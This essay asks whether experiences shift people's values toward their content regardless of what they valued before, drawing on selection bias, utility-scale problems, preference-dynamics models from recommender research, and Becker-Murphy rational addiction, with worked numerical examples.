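# Whether experiences change what people value, independently of what they valued before

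## What the question asks and why everyday examples cannot answer it

Decision theorists, economists, psychologists and philosophers study preference change, or how and why the things people want change over their lives. One question they share is whether people come to value whatever their experiences happen to contain. For example, Jonas is indifferent to chess at fourteen, when his school randomly assigns him to the chess club and requires him to attend for a year. By the next summer he plays most evenings, follows tournaments and would be upset if the club closed, although nothing he cared about a year earlier suggested he would come to value chess.

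The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a similar example, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*. A teacher pays an uninterested child in candy to play chess, with extra candy for a win. As long as the child wants only candy, cheating is a perfectly good way to get it. Later the child may start to enjoy the skills that chess calls for, and then a win by cheating is worthless to the child. A rough test of whether someone values an activity for its own sake is therefore to see what they do when the candy is removed, or when they can get it by a shortcut. MacIntyre uses the story to explain what a practice is and says only that the child *may* come to enjoy these skills, so it is not evidence of how often children do.

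Jonas's story also has several possible explanations. He may have learned something about chess, or he may have come to want different things. Boys pick up new interests at fifteen anyway, so the club may have had little to do with it.

### Utility, and preferences that rest on other preferences

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. If Jonas at fourteen prefers football to chess and likes chess and drawing equally, then 5 for football and 2 each for chess and drawing describe his preferences. So do 50, 7 and 7, because only the order matters when he knows what each choice will lead to. When the outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter, because he has to weigh each outcome by how likely it is.

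Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, describe a student deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in has a utility of 20, applying and getting rejected has −10, and not applying has 0. If the student thinks the chance of admission is 40 percent, applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is more than 0, so the student applies. If the student then learns that the chance is closer to 30 percent, the expected utility falls to 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1. The student now prefers not to apply, even though the utilities of the three outcomes have not changed.

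The preference for applying is a derived preference, meaning that it follows from another preference together with a belief, and so it changes with information. In Strohmaier and Messerli's simplest example, someone holds out two lottery tickets, one in each hand, and you don't care which you get. Then you learn that the ticket in the left hand is the winner, and you care a lot, because you wanted a winning ticket all along.

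A fundamental preference, by contrast, is not based on another preference combined with a belief. People who are repeatedly asked to justify what they want will at some point say that they just like one thing more than another. Strohmaier and Messerli think that preferences of this sort can change, and they give the example of an outgoing person who loves social events until a letter brings news that a loved one has died. Afterwards the person no longer wants company. As in the lottery ticket example, someone learns a fact and then wants something different. But the fact about the ticket gives its owner a reason to prefer it, given what they already wanted, while the death causes the person to avoid parties without giving them such a reason. So anyone who argues that a change of preference was "only learning" has to show that the new information, together with an older preference, justifies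 the new one, and not just that the person learned something.

Perhaps the bereaved person's change is derived after all, because they always wanted cheerful evenings and now expect parties to be miserable. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss a more general doubt, raised by the philosopher Richard Bradley: even a taste for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs, so maybe no preference is fundamental. They reply that the chain of justification has to end somewhere, because a finite mind cannot store an endless series of preferences and a series that loops back on itself justifies nothing. That seems right, but it only establishes that some preferences are fundamental, and for Jonas what matters is which ones. His new preference for chess is derived if he always liked hard puzzles and discovered that chess is full of them, but if no older liking combined with a belief explains it,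 a more basic preference has changed.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The weakest claim is that experience changes people's values at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four arguments that preferences really do change. Explanations that assume such change, through habit or parental influence for example, have often succeeded. Behaviour shifts with hormones, blood sugar and age. People notice their own preferences changing. And if appetites never changed, it would be hard to make sense of people's attempts to curb them. These are decent arguments for change, though hormones and ageing are not experiences in the relevant sense. Survey data across adulthood also show change without establishing that experience causes it. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, which draws on two German surveys covering more than 25 years, found that adults' values keep developing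 and that values that go beyond self-interest become more important with age. The researchers believe that life events drive much of this, but concede that they cannot exclude a genetic predisposition.

A stronger claim is that experience changes values *toward its content*, meaning that people come to value the things, activities or people involved in the experience more. This needs separate evidence because values can also change in other directions. In the bereavement letter example, the person's values changed, but not toward anything in the letter. Some people also come to loathe a trade after ten years in it, so the claim has to be about what happens on average.

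The boldest claim is that this shift toward content happens whatever the person valued beforehand. This means that if you picked people without regard to their values and gave them the experience, they would on average end up valuing its content more than they otherwise would have, though some might shift more than others. A stricter version is that the same would be true among people who started out indifferent or hostile. Jonas is the right kind of case for this stricter version, unlike a girl who begged her parents for chess lessons.

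### Why ordinary life cannot settle the boldest claim

Sailors tend to love the sea and nurses tend to care about looking after people. People choose experiences that suit them, and this self-selection would lead to such patterns even if experience never changed what anyone valued. These examples therefore cannot show that the work produced the values.

Suppose ten people buy season tickets to an orchestra and ten stay at home. At the end of the season, a researcher asks all twenty how much they value live orchestral music, from 0 to 10. The concert-goers average 7 and the others average 3. Several histories, listed below, would each produce those answers. Each is listed with the gap between the two groups that the researcher would have found if a lottery had decided who got the tickets.

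| What happened | Goers' average before | Stay-at-homes' average before | Gap afterwards, people choose | Gap afterwards, lottery chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goers already loved concerts, and nothing changed | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| The goers were somewhat keener, and the season added 2 points | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone started alike, and the season added 4 points | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When people choose for themselves, the gap is 4 in all three histories, so the researcher can't tell which one is true. A lottery mixes keen and unkeen people into both groups. In the first history, ticket-winners and losers both start around 5 and finish around 5. In the second, both groups start around 4 and the winners rise to 6. In the third, everyone starts at 3 and the winners rise to 7. These figures are averages over many draws, because a single draw among twenty people could be lopsided by chance.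 The table also assumes that concerts would affect all twenty people equally. The lottery makes the season an assigned experience, which is one that chance or an experimenter gives to people, so that it is unrelated to their prior values.

The econometrics textbook chapter *The Experimental Ideal* shows that the gap between people who had an experience and people who didn't equals the average effect on those who had it, plus the gap that would have existed between the two groups anyway. That second part, called selection bias, is 2 of the 4 points in the middle row of the table. The chapter illustrates it with an American survey from 2005, in which people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, where 1 is excellent and 5 is poor, while everyone else averaged 2.07. Sick people obviously go to hospital, so hardly anyone would conclude that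 hospitals ruin people's health. With concerts or chess, the bias mostly makes the experience's effect look more positive than it is, and it is much easier to miss.

Asking people about their values both before and after an experience gives better evidence, and where psychologists have done this, much of the apparent effect of the experience was already there at the start. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues surveyed English police trainees in their second week of training. The trainees already valued conformity and power more, and independence of thought less, than other Britons their age. Nine months later, after they had worked alongside experienced officers and made arrests, those values had not shifted significantly. Only 39 trainees answered both times, so the study could detect a medium-sized shift but not a small one.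 The same researchers followed psychology and business students throughout their degrees. From the first weeks, the psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than the business students did, and applicants to the two subjects differed in the same way 8 to 11 months before they were due to start. Polish migrants to Britain, who had changed country, language and social circle at once, showed clearer signs of taking on the values around them.

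Still, a before-and-after survey of people who chose their experience can mislead, because people may choose an experience to suit tastes that are already changing. Bardi and colleagues found that psychology students who were considering a career in management by their final year had come to value power more since their first year. The researchers could not tell whether the career plan had changed the students' values or the changing values had led to the plan. The economic theory paper *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) treats this ambiguity as a general feature of choice histories, because past choices both reveal what people prefer and alter what they will prefer later.

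A worse problem would remain even if the survey measured the change perfectly. Suppose a season of the orchestra's concerts adds 2 points for people who are already curious about music and nothing for anyone else, and only the curious buy tickets. A before-and-after survey of ticket-holders would then find a real rise of 2 points, caused by the concerts and in the direction of their content. But it would be false that the concerts have this effect whatever people valued beforehand. If tickets were assigned by lottery, a researcher could compare winners with losers within each group, and would find a difference of 2 points among the curious and 0 among the incurious.

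Even the best large study of chosen experiences has the same limit. *Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025) used surveys of about 300,000 American students at 477 colleges. Students tended to pick fields that matched their politics. But after adjusting for students' views on arrival, their life goals and the subject they intended to study, the study still found that economics and business students graduated about 0.14 standard deviations further right than comparable natural science students, and humanities and social science students about 0.09 further left. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.) To reverse these results, a hidden trait that predicted graduates' politics as well as their starting politics did would need to predict their choice of field orders of magnitude better than their starting politics did. So it is hard to put the whole shift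 down to self-selection. But some of the shift could easily be derived from values the students already held. A student who learns a new theory of what taxes do may change their mind about taxes while still wanting the same outcomes as before.

Compared with natural science students, economics and business students also came to put more weight on financial success, by 0.32 standard deviations, which looks more like a change in values. But *Majoring in Selection, and Minoring in Socialization* (2016) found that students' life goals on arrival predicted which subject they chose, and that the subject then had limited influence on their goals. Either way, few of these students resemble Jonas, whom a draw sent somewhere he did not want to go.

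### Four explanations

Assigning experiences by lottery would show whether the shift toward content happens and how large it is, but not whether people had changed or had only learned something. Four main explanations address that question.

- Underlying values stay fixed and experience merely uncovers them, as in the model of Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, where a consumer's tastes are constant and she estimates them from how much she enjoys what she consumes.
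- Familiarity is enough by itself, so that a year of looking at chessboards would make Jonas value chess more even if he got no pleasure from it and nobody argued for it.
- The reward he felt during the experience, from a win or a joke with a friend or a clever move, strengthened the thoughts and actions that came just before it, until chess itself attracted him.
- People come to value what they have chosen or worked for, and since Jonas did not choose chess, the year of effort would have to explain his case.

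## How a change of values is written as a change in utility

A utility function has no fixed unit or zero, so its numbers can change when a person's values have not. For example, utilities of 5, 2 and 2 for football, chess and drawing describe the same preferences for Jonas as 50, 20 and 20, or 105, 102 and 102. This holds even when he chooses between gambles, where the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter. If chess had a utility of 2 for him at fourteen and has a utility of 6 at fifteen, after a year at the chess club, the rise may mean only that someone used a different scale the second time.

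Utilities from before and after a change of values can be compared only if they are on the same scale. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares ignoring this to averaging the Earth's temperature from Celsius readings in the north and Fahrenheit readings in the south. His main example is Aneri, who is choosing between police work and a conservation job and expects that police training would make her value conformity more. Pettigrew writes her present utilities as 3 for police work and 5 for conservation, and her later utilities, as an officer, as 10 and 1. Her choices at each time can show which job she prefers then, but not whether the 3 and the 10 are on the same scale. Unless they are, we can say only that her preference has reversed, which could have happened because she came to like conservation less.

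### Finding a common scale

Decision theorists measure how strongly someone wants a thing at a given time by the risks that person will take to get it. On a scale where the worst evening Jonas can think of is 0 and the best is 100, chess has a utility of 20 if he is indifferent between an evening of chess and a gamble with a 20 percent chance of the best evening and an 80 percent chance of the worst. If a year later he is indifferent only when the chance of the best evening is 60 percent, chess has a utility of 60. This is a real rise only if his best and worst evenings are worth what they were before. If his best evening was football with friends, and it has lost two thirds of its value since he quarrelled with them, chess would go from 20 to 60 without his liking it any better.

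One proposed fix, the zero-one rule, stipulates that everyone's worst outcome counts as 0 and everyone's best as 1. Pettigrew rejects it with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible things. Suppose lemon ice cream is at 0.5 on Michael's scale, and he then thinks of a horror as far below his old worst outcome as his best outcome is above it. Lemon ice cream moves to 0.75, although it gives him no more pleasure. Experiences often show people better and worse things than they had imagined, so 0-to-10 survey ratings could shift in the same way if people take 10 to mean the best thing they know of. A boy who has seen a great tournament might rate his weekly club lower only because 10 now means something better to him.

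A better way is to measure the change against the gap in utility between two reference goods that the experience should not have affected. Jonas prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and nothing at the club had any bearing on that. If he valued chess and drawing equally at fourteen, and now values chess more by four times the gap between chocolate and vanilla, then chess has risen relative to drawing. This assumes that the gap between chocolate and vanilla is the same size as before.

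Pettigrew shows that the assumption is easy to overstate. After Aneri joins the police, the difference in value between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can stay the same for her, all else being equal. But the value of the whole prospect of eating chocolate ice cream changes, because that prospect includes the rest of her life, and she now expects to eat it as a police officer, which she has come to value. A constant difference gives her old and new utilities a common unit but no common zero. We can therefore compare the gap between chess and drawing before and after the change, but we can't tell whether chess rose in value or drawing fell.

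Pettigrew needs to fix the zero as well as the unit, because he wants to weigh Aneri's present values against her future ones across two different careers. He asks her to judge when two differences in value are equal. She might judge that the value she places on being an officer who eats chocolate ice cream has risen by as much as she used to prefer chocolate to vanilla. Two such judgments, about two different outcomes, fix both the unit and the zero. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, and it is less demanding than rating the absolute strength of a desire. However, the later Aneri makes the comparison, and she may misremember how much her earlier self cared.

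The other common approach is to see what people will give up for something. Pettigrew quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who thought that if a person was willing to risk death to escape a government that had barred him from university, this was a fairly sure sign of how much he valued an education. More often, the sacrifice is money or time. If Jonas would have paid nothing for the club at fourteen and would now pay 6 euros a week, he seems to value it more. This assumes that a euro is worth the same to him as before. If his weekly pocket money has gone up from 10 euros to 40, 6 euros may be a smaller sacrifice than 2 used to be. Time has a similar problem, since an evening is easier to give up once drawing has become boring. The risks he would take are a consistent measure only if his general willingness to take risks has not changed.

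Assigning the experience by lottery solves part of this problem. If pocket money rises at the same rate for the boys picked for the chess club and for the others, comparing the two groups cancels out the rise. But the comparison does not cancel out a change that the club itself causes in how much the boys value money. If a year of chess made boys careless about money, they would pay more for everything, and a researcher who asked only about chess would wrongly conclude that they had come to value chess more. Asking about an unrelated purchase as well would show that they would pay more for that too.

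### Three rules for how an experience moves a person's weights

With a common scale, we can describe a person by a list of weights, one for each feature that matters to them, and an experience by a list of how much of each feature it contains. Suppose the draw also sent Ines to the chess club. She dislikes chess, with a weight of −0.6, and loves music, with a weight of 0.8. Her rating of an evening is the sum of each weight times the amount of that feature. An evening with one unit of chess and no music, (1, 0), scores −0.6. An evening of chess with records playing, (1, 1), scores −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, so she would put up with it.

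Most of the explicit rules for how such weights change come from research on recommender systems, the software that picks songs, videos or news for people, because these systems give people content over and over again. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, write the simplest one, which they base on the effect of mere exposure:

new weights = old weights + rate × (content − old weights)

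Under this *pull rule*, a person moves a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever they encounter, however much they liked or hated it. With a rate of 0.1, Ines's weight on chess rises after one evening from −0.6 to −0.6 + 0.1 × 1.6 = −0.44. Her weight on music falls from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.72, although the evening had nothing to do with music.

Curmei and colleagues also offer a *surprise rule*, a form of reward-driven updating that compares the rating of a new experience with a baseline, the average of the person's past ratings. If the experience was better than the baseline, the weights move toward its content. If it was worse, they move toward the opposite of its content, which for an evening of chess is (−1, 0). A bigger surprise produces a bigger move. Suppose everything Ines did in the past month scored −1. An evening of chess at −0.6 is then a pleasant surprise, and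 her weight on chess rises a little, to −0.54. If her evenings usually score 0, the same evening is a disappointment, and the weight falls to −0.62.

Under *biased assimilation*, people move toward content they already like and away from content they already dislike. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, take this rule from earlier models of opinion polarisation. The rule adds the rate times the person's rating times the content to the old weights, then rescales the list so that its length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) is 1. For Ines the addition is 0.1 × (−0.6) × (1, 0) = (−0.06, 0), which gives (−0.66, 0.8). Dividing by the length of this list, about 1.04, gives about (−0.64, 0.77), so she now dislikes chess slightly more than she did.

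The table sets the results side by side. Its last column is for a classmate who was indifferent to chess, as Jonas was.

| Rule | Ines's weight on chess (−0.6 before) | Ines's weight on music (0.8 before) | Indifferent classmate's weight on chess (0 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward content | −0.44 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Surprise, when past evenings averaged −1 | −0.54 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Surprise, when past evenings averaged 0 | −0.62 | 0.76 | 0 |
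| Biased assimilation | −0.64 | 0.77 | 0 |

With repetition, the two rules' predictions differ much more. Under the pull rule, Ines starts to like chess on the fifth evening, and after fifteen her weights are about (0.67, 0.16). Under biased assimilation, her weights after fifteen evenings are about (−0.95, 0.30). Dean and Morgenstern prove that under this rule, a person who repeatedly meets the same content ends up fully for it or fully against it, without ever leaving the side they started on. Someone who starts at exactly zero stays there, so biased assimilation cannot explain how an indifferent Jonas came to love chess unless something else first gave him a slight liking for it.

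Curmei and colleagues simulated the surprise rule with a recommender that always offered a person's current favourite. The simulated person grew keener on it until their expectations caught up. A slightly disappointing experience then made their interest fall until they were completely bored, and the cycle began again with something else. The researchers know of no such cycle in the psychological literature and think this may mean they have written the rule badly.

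Under the pull rule, Ines's loss of interest in music doesn't show in her choices between evenings of chess and music. Her new weights, (−0.44, 0.72), are 0.9 times (−0.49, 0.8), and multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number changes none of their choices. So she chooses as if her weight on music had stayed at 0.8 and her weight on chess had risen from −0.6 to −0.49. The loss shows only when she compares music with something outside the list, such as money. If money is worth the same to her as before, she will now pay 10 percent less for a concert. Whether the pull rule describes people who gain one interest or people who trade one interest for another therefore depends on the common scale. The question doesn't arise in biased assimilation, as Dean and Morgenstern write it, because rescaling the weights to length 1 removes any overall growth or loss of enthusiasm.

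The pull rule also has an odd consequence for enthusiasts. Because it moves people's weights toward the amount of a feature in an experience, it makes them like the experience more only if they started below a certain level. If a chess lover with a weight of 0.6 does a small chess puzzle with content (0.3, 0), the weight drops to 0.57. Curmei and colleagues say that exposure makes people like content more under their rule, but their equation can reduce a strong liking when the content has little of the feature.

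For people who start out hostile or indifferent, though, the pull rule expresses as an equation the claim that experience shifts values toward its content whatever the prior values. Biased assimilation contradicts that claim. The two rules are hard to tell apart by studying people who choose their own experiences. Carla, for example, loves music as much as Ines does but starts at +0.6 on chess, and one evening at the club takes her weight on chess to 0.64 under either rule. A researcher who studied only girls who had signed up for chess would mostly observe girls like Carla. If the draw sends both girls to the club, the pull rule puts Ines at −0.44 and Carla at 0.64, so their average rises from 0 to 0.10. Biased assimilation puts them at −0.64 and 0.64, so they move apart while their average stays at 0. In that case, a researcher who compared only the averages of assigned and unassigned pupils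 might conclude that chess had no effect on anyone. Comparing within each group, as with the concert tickets, would correct the mistake.

People growing apart doesn't by itself favour biased assimilation either. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models users whose preferences always drift toward whatever a system recommends. It finds that the system can still polarise them if it mostly repeats what has worked and seldom tries anything new. Under a pull rule, people diverge because they get different content, whereas biased assimilation makes them diverge even when everyone gets the same content. An assigned experience could again reveal this difference.

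Nothing in these rules makes a change wear off once the experience stops. Curmei and colleagues therefore add a separate process, hedonic adaptation, in which each person's weights drift back toward a fixed baseline, whatever that person encounters. If the pull toward content were ten times as strong as this drift, and Ines's original weights were her baseline, endless evenings of chess would bring her weights to about (0.85, 0.07). After the club closed, her first weight would return all the way to −0.6. A survey on the last day of the year could not distinguish this temporary change in her values from a permanent one.

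Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their rules fit data from real people. The rules treat seeing a thing and doing it alike, and they assume that people already have a weight for things they have never encountered. The weights also don't show whether a change came from learning. Ines's weight would go from −0.6 to −0.44 whether she found chess less tedious than she had expected or came to mind tedium less, but in the first case only a derived preference would have changed.

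### Changing which features count

In the rules so far, experience changes how much each feature matters. The philosophers Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, suggest that it may instead change *which* features matter. In their model, every option has a position on many dimensions, but only the "motivationally salient" dimensions help form a person's preferences at a given time. For example, a casual wine drinker may choose by colour, sweetness and price, even after reading that wines also differ in acidity and oak. When acidity and oak start to matter to the drinker, the drinker's preferences change without any new information about the wines.

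Dietrich and List impose two conditions. If two options are alike on every salient dimension, the person is indifferent between them. And when a further dimension becomes salient, the preference between two options can change only if they differ on that dimension. As long as at least three dimensions are capable of swaying the person, these conditions hold exactly when the person's utility has the form

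u(x) = the sum of v_j(x_j) over the salient dimensions j

where x_j is the position of option x on dimension j, and each value function v_j stays the same no matter which other dimensions are salient. Dimensions that are not salient contribute nothing.

At fourteen, Jonas might care only about immediate fun, on which football scores 5 and chess 2. On depth, meaning how much there is to discover in a game, football would score 1 and chess 6, but he pays no attention to depth. After a year at the club he does, and the totals become 6 for football and 8 for chess. Chess is now his favourite, although no number in his value functions has changed. Dietrich and List explain the move away from big cars in a similar way. SUVs were as convenient as ever, and drivers had always known that they burned a lot of fuel, but energy efficiency began to matter to them.

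In this model, the value functions also share one unit across every set of salient dimensions, so we can say that chess used to be 3 units below football and is now 2 units above it. But the common unit depends on assuming that the value functions never change, which is a much bigger assumption than assuming that a taste for chocolate over vanilla stays constant.

Nothing in the model makes values shift toward the content of an experience. One of Dietrich and List's examples is a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, though the crash had nothing to do with charity. To get a shift toward content, one has to add the assumption that experiences tend to make their own features salient. That is plausible for a year at a chess club, but it doesn't settle whether a member ends up liking chess more or less. If Jonas starts to notice the long silence between moves,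 and his value function for silence is sharply negative, he would leave the club liking chess less. The experience changes what he pays attention to, but whether he likes what he notices still depends on the value functions he already had, including ones that had never affected his behaviour.

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) presents a later version of the model, which replaces the sum with a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, called a weighing relation. In the paper's example, a person choosing a cake ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. This person prefers a healthy cake without sugar to a sweet, unhealthy one when both properties count, but has the opposite preference when only sweetness counts.

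Ranking combinations of properties, unlike adding up a separate value for each property, allows the effect of one property to depend on another. For example, the child in MacIntyre's story at first cares only about winning the candy. Once the child also cares about how the game is won, the ranking can place a win by cheating no higher than no win at all, even if the child finds nothing wrong with cheating in games that nobody wins.

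One obvious objection is that anyone can use the model to explain any change afterwards by saying that a new property became salient. Dietrich and List reply that the model makes testable predictions once someone limits which properties can count, which situations make them count, or how the person ranks them. For example, if at most three yes-or-no properties can count at once, a person can sort options into at most eight levels of preference, because three such properties have eight combinations. The model is therefore testable in principle. But to test whether an experience shifts values toward its content, a researcher would have to predict before the school year starts which properties a chess club will make salient, and the model provides no way to do that.

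The model cannot represent gradual change, because salience is all or nothing. A liking that grows steadily over a year has to appear as a series of jumps. The weighing relation also stays fixed. If Jonas ranks "slow and silent" below having no notable properties, no experience can lead him to prefer a game *because* it is slow and silent, though people do seem to acquire such tastes.

It is also unclear whether a change in salience counts as a change of values. Jonas's new preference for chess over football is not derived, since it doesn't rest on a new belief, but it does follow from a ranking he already had and a shift in his attention. His values changed if a person's real values are whatever moves them to act, but not if they are the weighing relation, which stayed the same.

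### Values in how a person divides up the options

People have to divide the possibilities into options before they can rank their options. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Aronowitz (2024) argues that some of a person's values lie in that division. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist who sees no significance in separating meat from dairy. But Masha still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans dinner, and she still counts days from sunset.

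The question a person asks can change what they do even if their utilities stay the same. Suppose Masha would get a utility of 3 from spicy meat, 7 from mild meat, 6 from a spicy dairy dish and 0 from a mild one, and that she decides only one feature of her dinner, then takes whatever is available. If she asks "meat or dairy?", meat averages 5 and dairy 3, so she has meat. If she asks "spicy or mild?", spicy averages 4.5 and mild 3.5, so she has something spicy. An experience that only taught her to ask the second question instead of the first would change what she eats, and an observer could easily mistake this for a new love of spicy food.

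On the usual view, Masha's values have changed but her habits of thought have not yet changed to match. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent, and still holds some of her old values in the way she divides things up. Aronowitz argues that such divisions often have sources other than a person's current goals, including language, upbringing and past values. In one experiment she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event seemed to begin. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which fits the way French tends to use a new verb at that point. Since updating all one's divisions after every change of goals would take a lot of effort, Aronowitz thinks it makes sense for people to store some of their values in the divisions.

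The videos show that people divide up the world in ways their present goals don't explain, but not that these divisions are values. Aronowitz says she found no experiments on whether past values persist in present divisions. Masha's question could carry information about her past even if she doesn't care about the answer.

Another of her examples is closer to Jonas. Zaid does not care about birds, but he spends a lot of time with a brother who does. As they plan things together, Zaid slowly starts to classify things as his brother does, for example by whether a window has a coating that birds can see. He has heard no argument for caring about birds. Aronowitz holds that he now has some reason to start caring, because it is better for a person's values to fit together, though he could also restore the fit by dropping the new habit. She is not sure others will agree. If she is right, company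 unrelated to a person's prior values can, through habit alone, shift those values toward the companion's and give the person a reason to complete the shift.

However, two people can divide up possibilities in the same way and want opposite things. A poacher sorts the forest by where the rare birds nest just as carefully as a warden does. Aronowitz accepts that many different sets of goals can fit the same division, so a researcher who discovered how Zaid sorts windows could not work out a utility function from it, or tell whether he had come to value birds more, or by how much. Her argument also does not apply to ideal reasoners. In the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, splitting an option into finer possibilities never changes its value, and an ideal Masha would compare all four dinners and choose the mild meat, whichever question she had grown up asking.

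## The view that underlying values stay fixed

Whether a year at the club changed Jonas's utility function depends on what the function takes as its input. If the input is an evening of chess, which he valued at 2 points at fourteen and 6 at fifteen, the function has changed. But suppose he wants an evening to absorb him, and has always valued each unit of absorption at 1 point. At fourteen he couldn't tell a good position from a bad one, so an evening of chess gave him only 2 units. At fifteen he sees threats and plans all over the board, and the same evening gives him 6. He values the evening more because chess now absorbs him more, but his utility function over absorption hasn't changed.

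People who think that underlying values stay fixed believe that in most cases where someone's values appear to change, either the person's past has altered what an activity gives them, or the person has learned something about what they liked all along.

### Music, heroin and fashion

The best-known argument that underlying values stay fixed is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977), which compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. It argues that people don't want the things they buy for their own sake. They combine purchases with time and skill to produce what they do want, such as music appreciation, which takes hours of listening and an acquired ability to follow music. Each such product has a "shadow price", which is the value of the purchases and time the person needs to produce one more unit.

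Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner 2 units of appreciation and a practised listener 5, and both value their time at 10 euros an hour. A unit then costs the beginner 5 euros and the practised listener 2. The practised listener consumes more appreciation because it costs less, just as people buy more strawberries when the price falls in June. The economist Alfred Marshall had earlier written that hearing good music strengthens the taste for it, but Stigler and Becker think this remark explains nothing.

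Unlike Marshall's version, theirs also implies that practice can lead people to get more appreciation from music while listening for less time. If the fall in price leads someone to go from 10 units of appreciation to 30, she will spend 6 hours on music instead of 5. If she goes up to only 20 units, she will spend 4 hours.

Experience with heroin has the opposite effect, raising the price of the euphoria that users want. Each dose uses up some of what Stigler and Becker call "euphoric capital", so later doses produce less euphoria. Suppose a dose gives 10 units of euphoria at first and 4 after a year. A user who is still willing to pay for 8 units now needs two doses. Heroin use has doubled and euphoria has fallen, but the user wants euphoria exactly as much as before. Stigler and Becker argue that use grows because the demand for euphoria was insensitive to price in the first place, whereas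 economists usually say that addiction makes users insensitive to price.

Fashion looks like the hardest case, since people seem to love a coat one winter and find it ridiculous the next. Stigler and Becker suggest that people want social distinction from fashion, and get it by quickly adopting what others will soon approve of. Once everyone owns the coat, it no longer distinguishes anybody. This would explain why fashions concentrate on visible, short-lived things like clothes rather than engine pistons. People also have a reason to conform, because when some gain distinction, others lose it and have to spend more to catch up.

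They explain the stubbornness of older people similarly. The young adapt faster when a society changes, but this doesn't have to mean that their tastes are more open. Older people have spent decades acquiring skills and knowledge that suit the old conditions, and they have fewer years left to benefit from new skills, so they could have the same preferences as the young and still change less.

Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove directly that tastes are fixed, and they ask readers to judge the assumption by how useful it is. They object that an economist can explain any behavior by a change in tastes and then stop looking, whereas explanations based on prices and incomes must fit rules, such as that people buy less of a thing when its price rises. This is a good argument for looking for a change in prices first, but it doesn't rule out that tastes sometimes change.

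### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned this idea into a full theory. A person's utility at any moment depends on how much of a habit-forming good she consumes now, how much she consumes of everything else, and a *stock* that sums up her past consumption of the good. The stock grows with use and fades at a steady rate:

change in stock = current consumption − fading rate × stock

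The stock might consist of skill, tolerance or memories. The utility function never changes, but the stock that goes into it does.

For a habit to form, past use has to raise the benefit of present use. Suppose that for someone with stock S, the benefit of consuming c units in a week, measured in euros, is

(1 + 0.5 × S) × c − 0.5 × c²

The benefit of a little more is then 1 + 0.5 × S − c. Someone who takes each week as it comes will consume until this equals the price, which gives a simple rule:

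consumption = 1 + 0.5 × stock − price

At a price of 1 euro, a newcomer with no stock consumes nothing, while someone with a stock of 2 consumes 1 unit. The two have the same utility function, and each would consume what the other does if their pasts were swapped. An observer would still say that one likes the good and the other doesn't care for it.

Now suppose the good is chess and half of the stock fades every week. The school makes Jonas play 1 unit a week, so his stock goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75, and is practically 2 by the end of the year. When attendance becomes voluntary and costs 1 euro a unit, the rule implies that he will keep playing 1 unit a week. That exactly replaces what fades, so he will carry on indefinitely. A classmate who was not drawn stays at zero. An assigned experience would therefore lastingly shift whoever received it toward its content, without any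 change in the utility function.

The result is sensitive to how fast the stock fades. If 60 percent faded each week, Jonas would gradually drop chess after the year ended, and if only 40 percent faded, he would play more and more. Becker and Murphy emphasize such tipping points, where slightly more use leads to much more and slightly less leads to none. They think this is why few people keep using small amounts of cocaine or cigarettes for long.

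Becker and Murphy's addicts also look ahead, which makes the condition for a habit stricter. Each unit a smoker consumes now adds to a stock that will harm her later, so its full price is the market price plus the value of that future harm. (With a beneficial habit, one subtracts the future benefit.) In the simplest case they solve, more consumption now leads to more consumption later only if

(discount rate + 2 × fading rate) × a > b

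Here *a* is how much a unit of stock adds to the benefit of consuming a little more, and *b* is how fast the value of adding to the stock falls as the stock grows. With a discount rate of 0.1, a fading rate of 0.2 and *a* equal to 1, the left side is 0.5, so a habit can form if *b* is 0.4 but not if it is 0.6. People who discount the future heavily are more prone to habits, because the left side is larger for them.

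In this theory, a person can want a thing more and be worse off. Suppose each unit of stock in the example also does 1 euro's worth of damage to its owner's health each week. The person with a stock of 2 gains 0.5 from her weekly unit, after subtracting its price, but loses 2 in health, which leaves her at −1.5. The newcomer is at 0. If somebody stopped the first person from buying, she would be at −2. Becker and Murphy give a similar answer to critics who point out that real addicts are often miserable. They say addicts may well be unhappy, but would be even unhappier if they could not get the drug.

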